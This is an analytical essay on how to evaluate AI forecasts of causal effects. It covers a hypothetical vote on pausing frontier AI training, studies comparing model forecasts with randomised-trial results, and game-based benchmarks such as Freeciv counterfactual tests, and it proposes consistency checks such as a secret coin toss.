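The question "If the US pauses frontier AI training, will there be an AI disaster?" leaves out who brings about the pause, how long it lasts, what happens without it and what led to it. A senator who wants to know what her vote would cause could ask the following instead. The details are invented.

> I am a US senator. Next week the Senate will vote on a bill to pause frontier AI training. The House has passed it, the president has promised to sign it, and my vote will decide whether it passes. Support for the bill grew after an AI system carried out a cyberattack this spring that cost about $200 million. If I vote yes, then for two years no company may train a model in the US with more computing power than any released model has used. If I vote no, the bill fails and current law stays in force, though Congress may return to the subject later. In each case,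 what is the probability that an event caused mainly by AI will begin after the vote and do more than $1 billion of damage within three years of the vote? Everything before the vote is the same in both cases, including the attack and everyone's reasons for supporting the bill. Do not treat my vote as evidence about how dangerous AI is. After the vote, let companies, courts, foreign governments and later Congresses respond as they realistically would, and count the effects of those responses. Give both probabilities and explain what causes any difference between them.

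The deciding vote keeps the change small, as Lewis's account requires, because one person changing her mind is enough to produce the pause. A Senate this close to passing a pause may be a sign of dangerous times, but it is equally close under both options, so this doesn't bias the comparison. However, the answer doesn't apply to a Senate where the bill has no chance. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause today would need to ask about a different pair of options, campaigning and not campaigning.

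The outcome covers only events that begin after the vote, so that a disaster that prompted the bill doesn't count against the pause. Congress could repeal the law, so the decision may not fully meet FutureSearch's condition that it be hard to undo. The request therefore asks the forecaster to allow for the possibility that a later Congress ends the pause.

The sentence about the cyberattack is the easiest to forget, and it may matter a lot. A senator whose bill grew out of a gradual change in public opinion should say that instead. If no one has introduced a bill yet, she can submit the request twice, once with each history, and compare the two effects. She should also read the forecaster's rationale. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* suggests tightening the wording if the forecaster spends its effort interpreting the question instead of predicting what will happen.

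## How accurate are AI forecasts of causal effects when experiments can check them?

Nobody will ever see both what ControlAI achieves with an extra $1 million and what it achieves without it. But researchers run randomised trials to estimate many other causal effects. To find out whether tutoring raises test scores, for example, they might pick 200 of 400 pupils by lottery and tutor those. They still see each pupil's score only with tutoring or only without it. But the lottery doesn't depend on ability, family income or anything else about the pupils, so the untutored group shows roughly how the tutored pupils would have done without tutoring. The difference between the groups' average scores estimates the average treatment effect, which is the mean, over all the pupils, of the score with tutoring minus the score without.

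The estimate contains sampling error, because the lottery may happen to put more of the able pupils in one group. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation (SD, a measure of how much pupils differ) of 15 points. With 200 pupils in each group, the standard error of the gap is 15 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1.5 points. If tutoring really adds 3 points, the trial will usually report something between 1.5 and 4.5. Even a forecaster who says exactly 3 will miss the reported figure by more than a point on average. In squared terms, luck adds a fixed amount:

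expected (forecast − reported effect)² = (forecast − true effect)² + (standard error)²

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so forecasters do best by giving their honest estimate of the true effect. The Brier score also rewards honest estimates, but on a conditional question about someone's choice, it rewards an estimate of P(B|A), which can differ from the causal probability P(B|do(A)). Here a lottery decides who gets the treatment, so the two probabilities are equal and the ordinary grade rewards the causal answer.

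### From 14,103 questions to 1,459

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt 2026) is the best test of current models on such questions. Economists often register a trial in advance, publishing the intervention, the outcomes they will measure and sometimes a full analysis plan. Vivalt collected registrations from two public registries and kept those whose results first became public in 2026.

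Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from the registrations, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Neither model had access to the finished papers. One question was by how many percentage points a group of pricing schemes would change the chance that a shop visitor buys something. The forecasting models received the registration and the question, but had no web search or other tools. They gave an average forecast and a range.

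Most of the questions dropped out before the grading:

| Requirement | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written from the registrations of 39 papers | 14,103 |
| The paper reports a matching number | 5,307 |
| The number converts to a common scale | 3,171 |
| It measures a treatment effect | 3,068 |
| It passes stricter checks, mainly of the match with the question | 1,459 |

Vivalt kept only about one question in ten, mostly because she could not match the others to a single number in the paper. The remaining questions come from 36 papers on subjects such as AI tutoring, HIV medication, job search and electricity use at peak times. The models never had to forecast any results that researchers left out because they found them dull or awkward. Vivalt thinks randomised designs may reduce such selective reporting, but says her findings apply only to outcomes that a paper reports and that she could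 match.

Each model forecast results only from papers released after the training cutoff stated by its developer. For GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026.

### What does an error of 0.053 mean?

Test scores, sales and doses of medicine have different units, so Vivalt divides each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of its outcome. On the tutoring test, an effect of 3 points is 0.2 SD. Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 SD, which would be 0.8 points on that test. Its mean absolute error was 0.098 SD, or 1.5 points. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens to half of people without the treatment, the SD is 50 percentage points, so the median error would be just under 3 percentage points.

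Small errors are less impressive if the effects are also small, so Vivalt compares the models with two simple rules, one that always predicts zero and one that predicts the average effect in the other papers. The table shows the mean squared error of each on the 862 questions, with every paper weighted equally. The last column gives the square root of that error, converted to points on the tutoring test.

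| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Typical miss, in test points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 | 0.023 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 2.6 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.035 | 2.8 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 3.0 |

Astra's squared error is 47% lower than that of always predicting zero and 39% lower than that of the other papers' average. That average uses results that nobody had when the trials began, so the comparison may be unfair to Astra. I think the typical misses in the last column give a better sense of proportion. Always predicting zero, which requires no knowledge of the subject, would typically miss by 3.0 points, and the best model would miss by 2.2.

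Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the trial results. On the 538 questions where Vivalt could calculate the standard error, she subtracted its square from the squared error, as the formula above suggests. This reduced Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015, compared with 0.038 for always predicting zero. Chance variation in the trials therefore accounted for almost two-fifths of Astra's measured error.

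The newest models differ only slightly in accuracy. On the papers since May, Astra scored 0.021 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.023, where lower is better. GPT-5.5 had a worse score of 0.032 on all the papers since January, because the papers since May reported smaller effects and were easier to forecast.

Vivalt also asked the models for a range that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. Five models' ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, which is statistically consistent with 80%. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, and its ranges contained the effect 65.3% of the time. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, so a range's width gave some indication of how hard the effect was to predict. A funder could use these widths to decide which programmes most need a real trial.

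Repeating an identical request changed Astra's forecasts by only 0.011 SD on average. Yamaoka and colleagues had found much less consistency when they asked models to put numbers on a causal diagram. Vivalt also tried asking the model to start from similar past studies or to consider several scenarios, but neither prompt improved accuracy across the models.

### Had the models already seen the results?

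A model might remember a result instead of forecasting it. Economists often present findings at seminars before the paper comes out, so using only papers published after a model's training cutoff doesn't rule this out. Vivalt searched for early disclosures in companion papers, conference abstracts, authors' websites and the press, and dropped a whole paper if any of its results had come out too soon. She also asked the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none from the 39 papers but some from papers she had excluded, which suggests that asking works at least sometimes.

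If a few leaked papers caused the good scores, a model should lose its advantage when the papers it forecast best are removed. Vivalt removed up to half of them, and each model still beat the average of the other papers.

Registrations sometimes contain strong hints about the results. Three of the 21 papers since May had registrations that included findings from a pilot, and those three supplied 611 of the 862 questions. One was a study of racial discrimination in nursing home admissions, whose pilot had found differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points. Using a pilot is good forecasting, but a person facing a new decision rarely has one. Without the three papers, Astra's error rises only slightly, to 0.023, compared with 0.044 for always predicting zero. The main result still holds, though it is then based on 251 questions from 18 papers.

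Eighteen or 21 papers is a small sample. A few badly forecast papers account for much of the average error, but Astra's score stays between 0.018 and 0.022 when any single paper is left out.

### Simulating the participants

Vivalt's models were given a plan and predicted an effect. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 differently in a study published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants. In a typical survey experiment, each participant reads one of several messages, chosen at random, and then answers the same questions as everyone else.

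According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz, GPT-4 received the design of the experiment and profiles of invented participants, with their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and general outlook. It predicted how each participant would answer. The researchers then compared the simulated answers across the different messages, as they would with real answers, so GPT-4 never had to say what the effect would be.

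The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 over 476 effects, where 1 would mean that forecasts and results lie on a straight line. For unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90. The *Nature* version also reports high correlations for studies that weren't public before the training cutoff, so memory can't explain the result.

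However, the simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley stresses in a commentary on the study. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If three messages change people's answers by 1, 2 and 3 points and the forecasts are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. Yet the forecasts are as far off as if they had all been zero. A campaign could rely on such forecasts to choose between messages, but not to decide whether the best message is worth its cost, unless it knew to halve them.

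The models in Vivalt's study seem to have exaggerated effects much less. For the three newest, the line of best fit between forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 would be ideal. The two studies used different models, experiments and methods, so we can't tell which of these explains the smaller exaggeration.

GPT-4's forecasts correlated less strongly with the results in a second collection of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions at once. The correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. taz describes these as studies with field experiments, which observe people in ordinary life. The drop therefore matters for policy, which usually has to change what people do and not only what they say in a survey.

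In an older test, GPT-4 chose among possible outcomes of published field experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that it was right about 78% of the time, but less often for studies about gender or conducted outside the West. GPT-4 may have known some of the answers because the experiments were already published.

#### Confounding inside a simulation

A simulated experiment can be confounded even when researchers give the same invented people each message in turn. This keeps age and party the same across groups, but anything the profile leaves out can still differ. Suppose a model simulates a 40-year-old woman who can buy a coffee for $3, and then the same woman when the price is $8. The model may infer from the higher price that she is in an expensive hotel and has money to spend. It would then underestimate how many customers a price rise drives away. *The AI interviewer*, which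 evaluates language models as interviewers, cites researchers who warn of confounding when models stand in for participants.

Simulating participants also requires predicting each person's response, which isn't needed to forecast the effect directly. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that "digital twins", models set up to imitate particular people, don't yet reproduce those people's views. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, which may be why simulated effects can still be useful. But some of Vivalt's outcomes, such as test scores after months of tutoring, would be very hard to simulate one pupil at a time. A model that forecasts the effect directly can instead rely on what it has read about similar programmes.

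In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 210 past experiments, which improved their simulated responses in studies the models had not seen.

### How well do people forecast trials?

People also overestimated effects, on average, in the 53,298 forecasts that DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed in *Forecasting Social Science*. The forecasts covered 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. The average forecast still predicted the real effect fairly well. Forecasters with expertise in the field were no more accurate, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. Vivalt's models, by contrast, made smaller errors where they gave narrower ranges.

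In the field trial described in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, forecasters stayed too optimistic even after hearing that a pilot had found no effect. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) examined five studies in which 640 professionals had predicted the results of experiments. The professionals did no better than simple rules such as "behavioural interventions have no effect", and often did worse. Always predicting zero is therefore a stronger baseline than it sounds, and the fact that the AI models beat it is some evidence of skill.

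The average of a group's forecasts is much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds* used 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts. Individual experts picked the more effective of two policies 65% of the time, and averaging the forecasts of 30 experts raised this to 86%. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, found that the experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones.

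GPT-4 could already predict the results of some experiments about as well as a crowd. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared it with 119 experts on one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the experts' pooled forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's. Bickley notes that in the *Nature* study, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

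Vivalt compares her models with simple rules and past studies, not with people forecasting the same trials, so we don't know whether GPT-6 Astra would beat a panel of 30 economists. But a grantmaker usually asks one or two colleagues, and the evidence on individual experts suggests that Astra would be a better source than they would.

### From many pupils to one grant

Grant decisions can involve much larger effects than the models have usually had to forecast in trials. FutureSearch forecast that $1 million would produce a 31-point gain for ControlAI, from a baseline of 39%. On Vivalt's scale, that gain is 0.64 SD, while the effects reported in the papers since May were typically 0.2 SD. The gain may still be real, because few trials change anything as much as $1 million would change ControlAI.

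The forecast for the Tarbell Center has the opposite problem, because it predicts a gain of only three points, from 78% to 81%. If the forecasts were as accurate as Astra's are for trials, the average error would be about four points, more than the predicted gain, so the donor couldn't tell from the forecast whether the money would help at all.

A trial also averages over many cases, but a donor is deciding on a single grant. An average gain of ten points could mean that a donation adds 20 points for half of all organisations and nothing for the rest, and the donor needs to know which half this organisation is in. Models seem to be worse at predicting how effects differ between cases. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor.

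Even trials of the same programme often find different effects. Vivalt had earlier collected 635 evaluations of development programmes, such as cash transfers to poor families. Predicting the effect in one study from other studies of the same programme and outcome gave a mean absolute error of 0.170 SD, compared with Astra's 0.098 SD on a different set of trials. This comparison overstates Astra's advantage, because the effects in the older collection were larger. After Vivalt rescaled them, the difference in squared error was no longer statistically significant. According to the description of her 2021 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, development studies generalise "surprisingly little" across contexts, so a model that knew every past trial would still have to judge how a new setting differs from earlier ones.

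Trials also usually cover a shorter period than the decisions we want advice on, and they measure fewer consequences. One of Vivalt's papers covers three months of patent drafting with AI, and another covers two years of AI tutoring. Trials also typically include too few people to change the world around them. Suppose a trial finds that coaching helps unemployed people find jobs. If some of them take jobs that other applicants would have got, a national programme will reduce unemployment by less than the trial suggests, so even a correct forecast of the trial's result can be a bad forecast of the policy's effect.

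A trial registration describes its intervention in far more detail than most policy questions do. A senator asking about a bill that nobody has drafted can't supply that much detail. Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be more accurate when descriptions were longer, and she warns that well-documented trials may be the easiest to forecast.

Two of the 39 papers studied real policies without random assignment. One looked at phone bans in schools and the other at rules against buying sugary drinks with SNAP benefits, the US government's food aid. Both compared changes in outcomes where the policy applied with changes elsewhere. Leaving out the SNAP study raises Astra's mean squared error slightly, from 0.021 to 0.022, so Astra must have forecast that study's effects better than average. But always predicting zero also does worse without the study, which means the reported effects were small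 and fairly easy to forecast, and a single study is weak evidence of how well Astra forecasts the effects of such policies.

### The trap that trials leave out

The biggest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show whether models can account for confounding. Suppose that tutoring raises scores by 3 points, but schools mostly tutor pupils who have fallen behind, so tutored pupils score 9 points lower than the others. If a head teacher asks how pupils will score with and without tutoring, a model could answer with the 9-point deficit. That would be a correct conditional forecast, but it would badly mislead a head teacher deciding whether to offer tutoring. In a trial that assigns tutors by lottery, the answer to both the conditional and the causal question is a 3-point gain, so a model could get a perfect score without ever distinguishing between them.

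Astra's good results in the trials suggest that it has learned a fair amount about what treatments do when they are assigned at random. A model's training text presumably contains many comparisons like the 9-point deficit, because most people who receive help needed it. If Astra simply repeated those comparisons, it would predict that tutoring lowers scores in the trial, and it would do worse than a forecaster who always predicts no effect.

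A model can tell from a trial's registration that the treatments were assigned at random. A question about a grant or a pause on AI training doesn't specify random assignment, and the decision may well be a sign of something else, such as a foundation's private information or a recent disaster. A good score on trials shows that a model knows about effects, but not whether it will ignore what a decision signals.

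A researcher could run that test with the prompts and registrations Vivalt kept, by deleting every mention of random assignment, making each trial read like an ordinary plan to introduce a programme, and asking the models for the effect again. The trial's result would still be the right answer. If the forecasts moved towards the difference between people who usually get such help and people who don't, the models would have mistaken that difference for the programme's effect. Researchers could also use simulated worlds, whose designers can add a confounder and know both the true effect and the confounded difference.

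A user can phrase a causal question as a forecast of an experiment, the kind of question on which the models have a track record. Instead of asking what a grant would do, a foundation could describe 200 organisations like the applicant, say that a lottery gives half of them the money, and ask how much more often the winners succeed. Specifying a lottery makes it clear that receiving the grant is not evidence about the organisation. The answer will be an average over the 200, so the foundation still has to judge how its applicant differs from the rest. If the foundation actually held the lottery, it could also check the forecast.

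## What can simulated worlds show about counterfactual forecasts?

Even if a foundation awarded grants by lottery among 200 organisations, it would never learn what any one winner would have done without the grant. In a computer simulation, researchers can see what happens both ways in the same case. They save the simulated world, change one thing in a copy, and let both versions run. The forecaster sees only the saved world and gives the probability of an outcome in each version. If the simulation involves chance, researchers can run each version many times and compare the forecast probability with how often the outcome occurred.

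Suppose someone wrote the invented election as a program and ran it 1,000 times with each nominee. The share of runs Newsom won as nominee would usually be within three points of his true 68% chance. A single question would then distinguish a forecaster who says 68% from one who says 60%. That took about 540 questions when each outcome was only a yes or a no.

### FOCUS

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, built a programme on this idea. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* gives July 2018 as the planned start. According to IARPA's *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017), counterfactual forecasts are often the basis for new working practices, but hardly anyone had measured how accurate they are. For example, a review of an intelligence failure may conclude that analysts would have avoided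 it by double-checking their assumptions. Because nobody can re-run history, IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier IARPA project identified the superforecasters, was one of the competitors. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he says that IARPA chose the video game Civilization 5, in which rival civilisations expand, trade and fight. Like real history, the game is complex and partly random, and early events shape later ones. Teams had to judge, for example, whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war.

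The questions in FOCUS were about histories that had already unfolded, so participants could use what had actually happened as evidence. That evidence isn't available for questions about a choice still to be made.

In one published study, *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, teams of three learned one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi, then spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions. Each member studied the background, listed at least five causes with their direction and strength, and made a forecast. The team then discussed its disagreements, and members revised their numbers.

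Widmer and colleagues compared ways of combining the three members' answers. Including each person's first forecast as well as the revised one worked best, lowering the error by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members who were more accurate about the factual outcome raised the error by 0.0019. These differences are tiny, but they give no reason to think that people who are good at predicting what happened are also good at judging what would have happened.

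IARPA claims that FOCUS helped analysts answer such questions correctly, but its summary includes no figures. Widmer and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether the training itself made anyone more accurate. This is little public evidence for a large programme. One team's project alone was worth $4.5 million, according to Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum*.

### Will Komi have more than 25 cities?

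The Forecasting Research Institute has applied the method to language models in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which uses Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on the Civilization series. Computer players run every civilisation. The program stops at turn 60 and produces a world report of roughly 300 lines, with tables of each civilisation's money, technology, cities and army, a list of events, and six maps. The forecaster gets this report but cannot search the web.

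In one of the worlds, a civilisation called Komi dominates the north-east. It has 19 cities, 261 gold coins and a despotic government. The Lippians are smaller but growing, and two other civilisations have lost all their land. One question is whether Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The program continues the game to turn 240, counts Komi's cities and gives the forecast a Brier score.

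To make a causal question, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game, edit it and play the copy. One edit added 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and the other switched its government to a republic. In an invented example, the edit gives Komi the gold. A model forecasts a 60% chance that Komi will have more than 25 cities without the gold and a 70% chance with it, and Komi ends up with 28 in the edited game. The 70% forecast scores 0.09, and the original 60% forecast scores 0.16 against the same edited game. Lee and colleagues call the difference, 0.07, the intervention gain.

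They report this gain for nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model's average gain was between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic edit and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold edit. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, the same models' Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the game is hard to predict. Lee and colleagues give gains rather than full scores for the nine models on the edited games, so we can't tell whether the causal questions were harder.

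A positive gain also doesn't prove that a model predicted the effect correctly. Komi might have reached 28 cities without the gold. If a model's ordinary forecasts tend to be too low, any good news that raises them will produce a gain, even if the news changes nothing in the game. To rule this out, researchers would also have to score the same shift in the forecasts against the unedited game.

Lee and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with a placebo, a condition with no content. The model's Brier score hardly changed, going from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real condition, a switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. They conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but 0.360 is much worse than the score for always saying 50%, so the response can't have been good. This result is also hard to reconcile with the gains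 of the other nine models. Lee and colleagues describe these tests as demonstrations and leave repeated runs of each branch to future work.

Models that did well on the game's ordinary yes-or-no questions also tended to do well on ForecastBench's questions about real events. The rank correlation across 30 models was 0.43, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Nobody has shown such a link for the causal questions.

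### Losing to a forecast of "no effect"

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) ran a larger test with the same game. It generated 475 worlds and tried eleven kinds of edit, such as changes to a civilisation's treasury, its cities, its leader's personality or its attitude to its neighbours. It continued each saved game in four ways: unedited, unedited a second time, with the real edit, and with a placebo edit that should make little or no difference. The second unedited run matters because reloading a game can change how the program uses its random numbers, so two unedited copies can diverge.

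The main measure of effect size is

1 − (sum of errors in the predicted effects) ÷ (sum of the real effects, ignoring their signs).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts no effect scores 0. If an edit adds two cities and the forecaster predicts that it will add six, the error is four and the score is 1 − 4/2 = −1. The table gives results for forecasters who could see the whole map. In the first column of figures, zero means no better than extending the trend, and in the second it means no better than chance.

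| Forecaster | Ordinary quantities | Direction of effect | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

Most models guessed the direction of an effect better than chance, but all eleven predicted its size less accurately than a forecaster who always predicts no effect. Their usual error was predicting too large a change. When a model got the direction right, it predicted more than twice the real change in 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. Models also changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits as for real ones. This is a concern for anyone who asks an AI forecaster to compare options, because merely describing a change may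 make the model predict a difference.

The ranking of the models also changes between columns. GLM-5.3 was the best at ordinary quantities but only about half as good as Opus 5 at the direction of effects. A good record on ordinary questions may therefore not carry over to questions about effects, and this is more direct evidence of that than the FOCUS result.

Li and colleagues also had four models advise an AI agent playing the game. Plans made with advice from Opus 5 or Sol scored 1.3 to 1.4 points higher in the game than the agent's own revised plans. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered the score by 0.7 points, although Kimi was better than both at ordinary forecasts. With only four advisers, this could easily be chance.

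The benchmark's overall index correlates strongly, at 0.79 to 0.95, with real forecasting leaderboards. But each comparison covers only four to six models, and the index mixes the causal questions with ordinary forecasts and guesses about hidden traits. These correlations therefore can't show that success on the causal questions predicts anything outside the game.

### Inputs the model has never seen

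In game worlds, nobody knows the exact effect of an edit before running the world. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with simulators that engineers use for data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. It takes a series from a simulator, such as a computer's processor use, and adds a formula for how the series responds to certain inputs, so the effect of any change is known exactly.

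The forecaster sees a long history in which the inputs have changed several times, and must forecast the series for one more change. The inputs' new values either repeat an earlier change (a "replay" task) or go beyond anything in the history (a "novel" task). For example, if an input had previously risen to at most 1.2 times its normal level, a novel task might raise it to 1.6 times.

The score is the percentage by which a forecaster reduces the error of simply repeating the last observed value.

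| Forecaster | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 43% |
| TS-ICL, a model built for time series | 80% | 24% |
| Linear regression | 49% | −7% |

Language models did best, beating even models built for this kind of data, but every forecaster did much worse on novel tasks. The drop was larger when several inputs moved together. Opus 4.8 scored 75% on novel tasks with one input and 19% with five. A longer record of past moves helped, raising its score on novel tasks from 24% with the shortest records to 58% with the longest.

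Most policy questions resemble the novel tasks with short histories. No country has paused frontier AI training, and a pause would change investment, staffing and foreign competition at the same time. But the tasks give a model only numbers and labels, while a forecaster asked about a pause can draw on economics and the history of other technologies.

### Causal judgement or knowledge of the game?

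Models did poorly in Freeciv, but on randomised trials current models clearly beat the rule of always predicting no effect. The most likely reason is that their training data contains much more about tutoring and cash transfers than about the effect of receiving 500 gold at turn 60.

Li and colleagues' results support this. The second Sol in the table is the same model with the same view of each world, but it also had tools and a manual that combined the game's rules with patterns from 447 other worlds. Its score for the size of effects rose from −0.60 to 0.13, and it mostly stopped reacting to placebos. A model with no causal judgement could hardly have improved so much. Much of what the benchmark measures must therefore be knowledge of Freeciv.

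A low score in the game may understate how well a model would judge a policy it has read about, but a high score may only mean that it has learned the game's rules. Nobody can write a manual for Congress in the same way, because records of 447 other Congresses don't exist. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not transfer to worlds where opponents adapt as people do.

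The researchers also created some of the game's causal relationships. In the standard version of Freeciv, several of the leaders' personality traits had little or no effect and wars rarely ended, so Li and colleagues rewrote parts of the program. A forecaster who relied on real history would have been wrong about the original game and might be wrong about the new one in a different way. Tetlock likewise warned FOCUS teams to be careful about applying real-world knowledge to Civilization. He called it a "leap of faith" to assume that people who learn to reason well in simulated worlds will do better in the real one.

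At least one finding from a simulated world has also held in the real one, though it concerns ordinary forecasts rather than counterfactual ones. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) asked models to forecast ranges for quantities in the strategy game Freeciv, such as a civilisation's gold. More capable models gave better ranges 30 turns ahead but worse ones 210 turns ahead. They raised the top of their range to follow rapid growth, so they missed by more when war or collapse ended it.

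Merrill and colleagues then found the same pattern in real data on Covid cases, US house prices, hyperinflation and measles. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop Brazil's inflation but followed the trend anyway, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high. Without the game, researchers might have taken much longer to notice the problem, because it doesn't show up in the usual yes-or-no scores. The problem also matters for causal forecasts of quantities like AI labs' revenue, since an error that grows with the trend can easily exceed a policy's effect.

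I think simulated worlds are best used to expose specific faults, which researchers can then look for in real forecasts. They are much less useful for certifying that a forecaster is reliable.

### A confounder of known strength

The most important fault here is answering a causal question with a conditional probability, and a simulator could expose it clearly. Suppose the world report doesn't include whether Komi's ruler is peaceful or warlike, and the two are equally likely. Peaceful rulers turn Komi into a republic in 80% of games, and warlike ones do so in 20%. Komi ends up with more than 25 cities in 70% of games under a peaceful ruler and 30% under a warlike one, and its form of government has no effect on this.

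Among games in which Komi becomes a republic without intervention, 80% have a peaceful ruler, so Komi passes 25 cities in 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of them. In the other games, the figure is 38%. But if researchers edit the saved game to impose a form of government, the figure is 50% for either form. If a model's answers to the causal question were 62% and 38%, they would imply a 24-point benefit that doesn't exist. Answers of 56% and 44% would imply a 12-point benefit, so half of the confounding would remain.

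None of the three benchmarks includes this test. Lee and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of forecast and describe how to collect the conditional kind, by counting how often events occur together across many unedited games, but they haven't released those questions. Li and colleagues record the hidden personality traits that such a test would need, but they don't ask for conditional forecasts to compare with the causal ones. Ashok and colleagues leave confounded inputs to future work. They set the inputs in their histories themselves, so a model is right to project past associations, as it would be in a randomised trial.

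ACED comes closer, because some of its simulated worlds are confounded, but it lets a model experiment before answering.

The missing test would require little change to the existing setup. Researchers would have to make sure the report doesn't reveal the ruler's temperament. They could also give every model the percentages for each kind of ruler. If a model still answered 62% and 38% to the causal question, ignorance of Freeciv could not explain those answers.

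## How can a causal forecast be judged when its outcome will never be observed?

Randomised trials and simulated worlds provide answers to check a forecast against. A senator voting on a pause in AI training has no such answer, but she can still look for signs that a forecast is wrong. Some of these signs take years to appear, but others show up within minutes because they depend only on how the forecaster answers related questions.

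### Ask again with a coin

One way to detect a conditional answer to a causal question is to ask again with the choice made at random. The senator could write that she will toss a coin in private, vote yes on heads and no on tails, and never tell anyone about the toss. The toss is unrelated to how dangerous AI is, so the conditional and causal answers to this version are the same. A forecaster that answered her original question causally should give roughly the same probabilities as before. If it first gave 62% with a pause and 8% without one, and now gives 10% and 9%, its first answers were conditional.

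The toss has to be secret. If people learned that a coin had decided the law, companies might defy it, and the forecaster would be right to take that into account.

A second test changes what we tell the forecaster about how the party chooses its candidate. In the invented election, the party usually picks Ocasio-Cortez in a crisis and Newsom otherwise. We could instead say that it does the opposite, or that it tosses a coin. The correct answers would then be as follows, with Ocasio-Cortez's chance of winning first and Newsom's second.

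| How the party chooses | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Ocasio-Cortez mostly in a crisis | 83%, 53% | 60%, 68% |
| By coin toss | 60%, 68% | 60%, 68% |
| Ocasio-Cortez mostly without a crisis | 43%, 89% | 60%, 68% |

Changing the story should change the conditional answers a lot without affecting the causal ones. The test is fair only if the versions of the story differ only in what would lead to the choice. News that a cyberattack has already happened changes the danger itself, so it should change the causal answers too. The bill's terms and enforcement must also be the same in every version.

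Nobody seems to have run either test on forecasts, so both are proposals. In the closest study, Lin and colleagues had small models change a fact in a problem and then change it back. They warn that a model that can see its first answer may learn to repeat it, so each version should go into a separate conversation. They also asked again until the answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. That can improve the final answer, but it would ruin the test by hiding the mismatches.

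Any rewording can shift an answer a little, even one that shouldn't matter. Andrews and Sarkar added remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to questions about share prices. Most of the remarks made the answers of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, significantly less consistent with one another. Repeating the same question wouldn't have revealed this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical across five attempts. The coin test therefore needs a control, such as the original request with a remark about the senator's morning coffee. A shift counts against the forecaster only if it is clearly larger than the one the coffee remark produces.

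A forecaster that says 50% to everything passes the coin test but would fail the test with changed stories, because its conditional answers would stay the same. A forecaster that separates the two questions perfectly could pass both tests and still be wrong about what a pause does.

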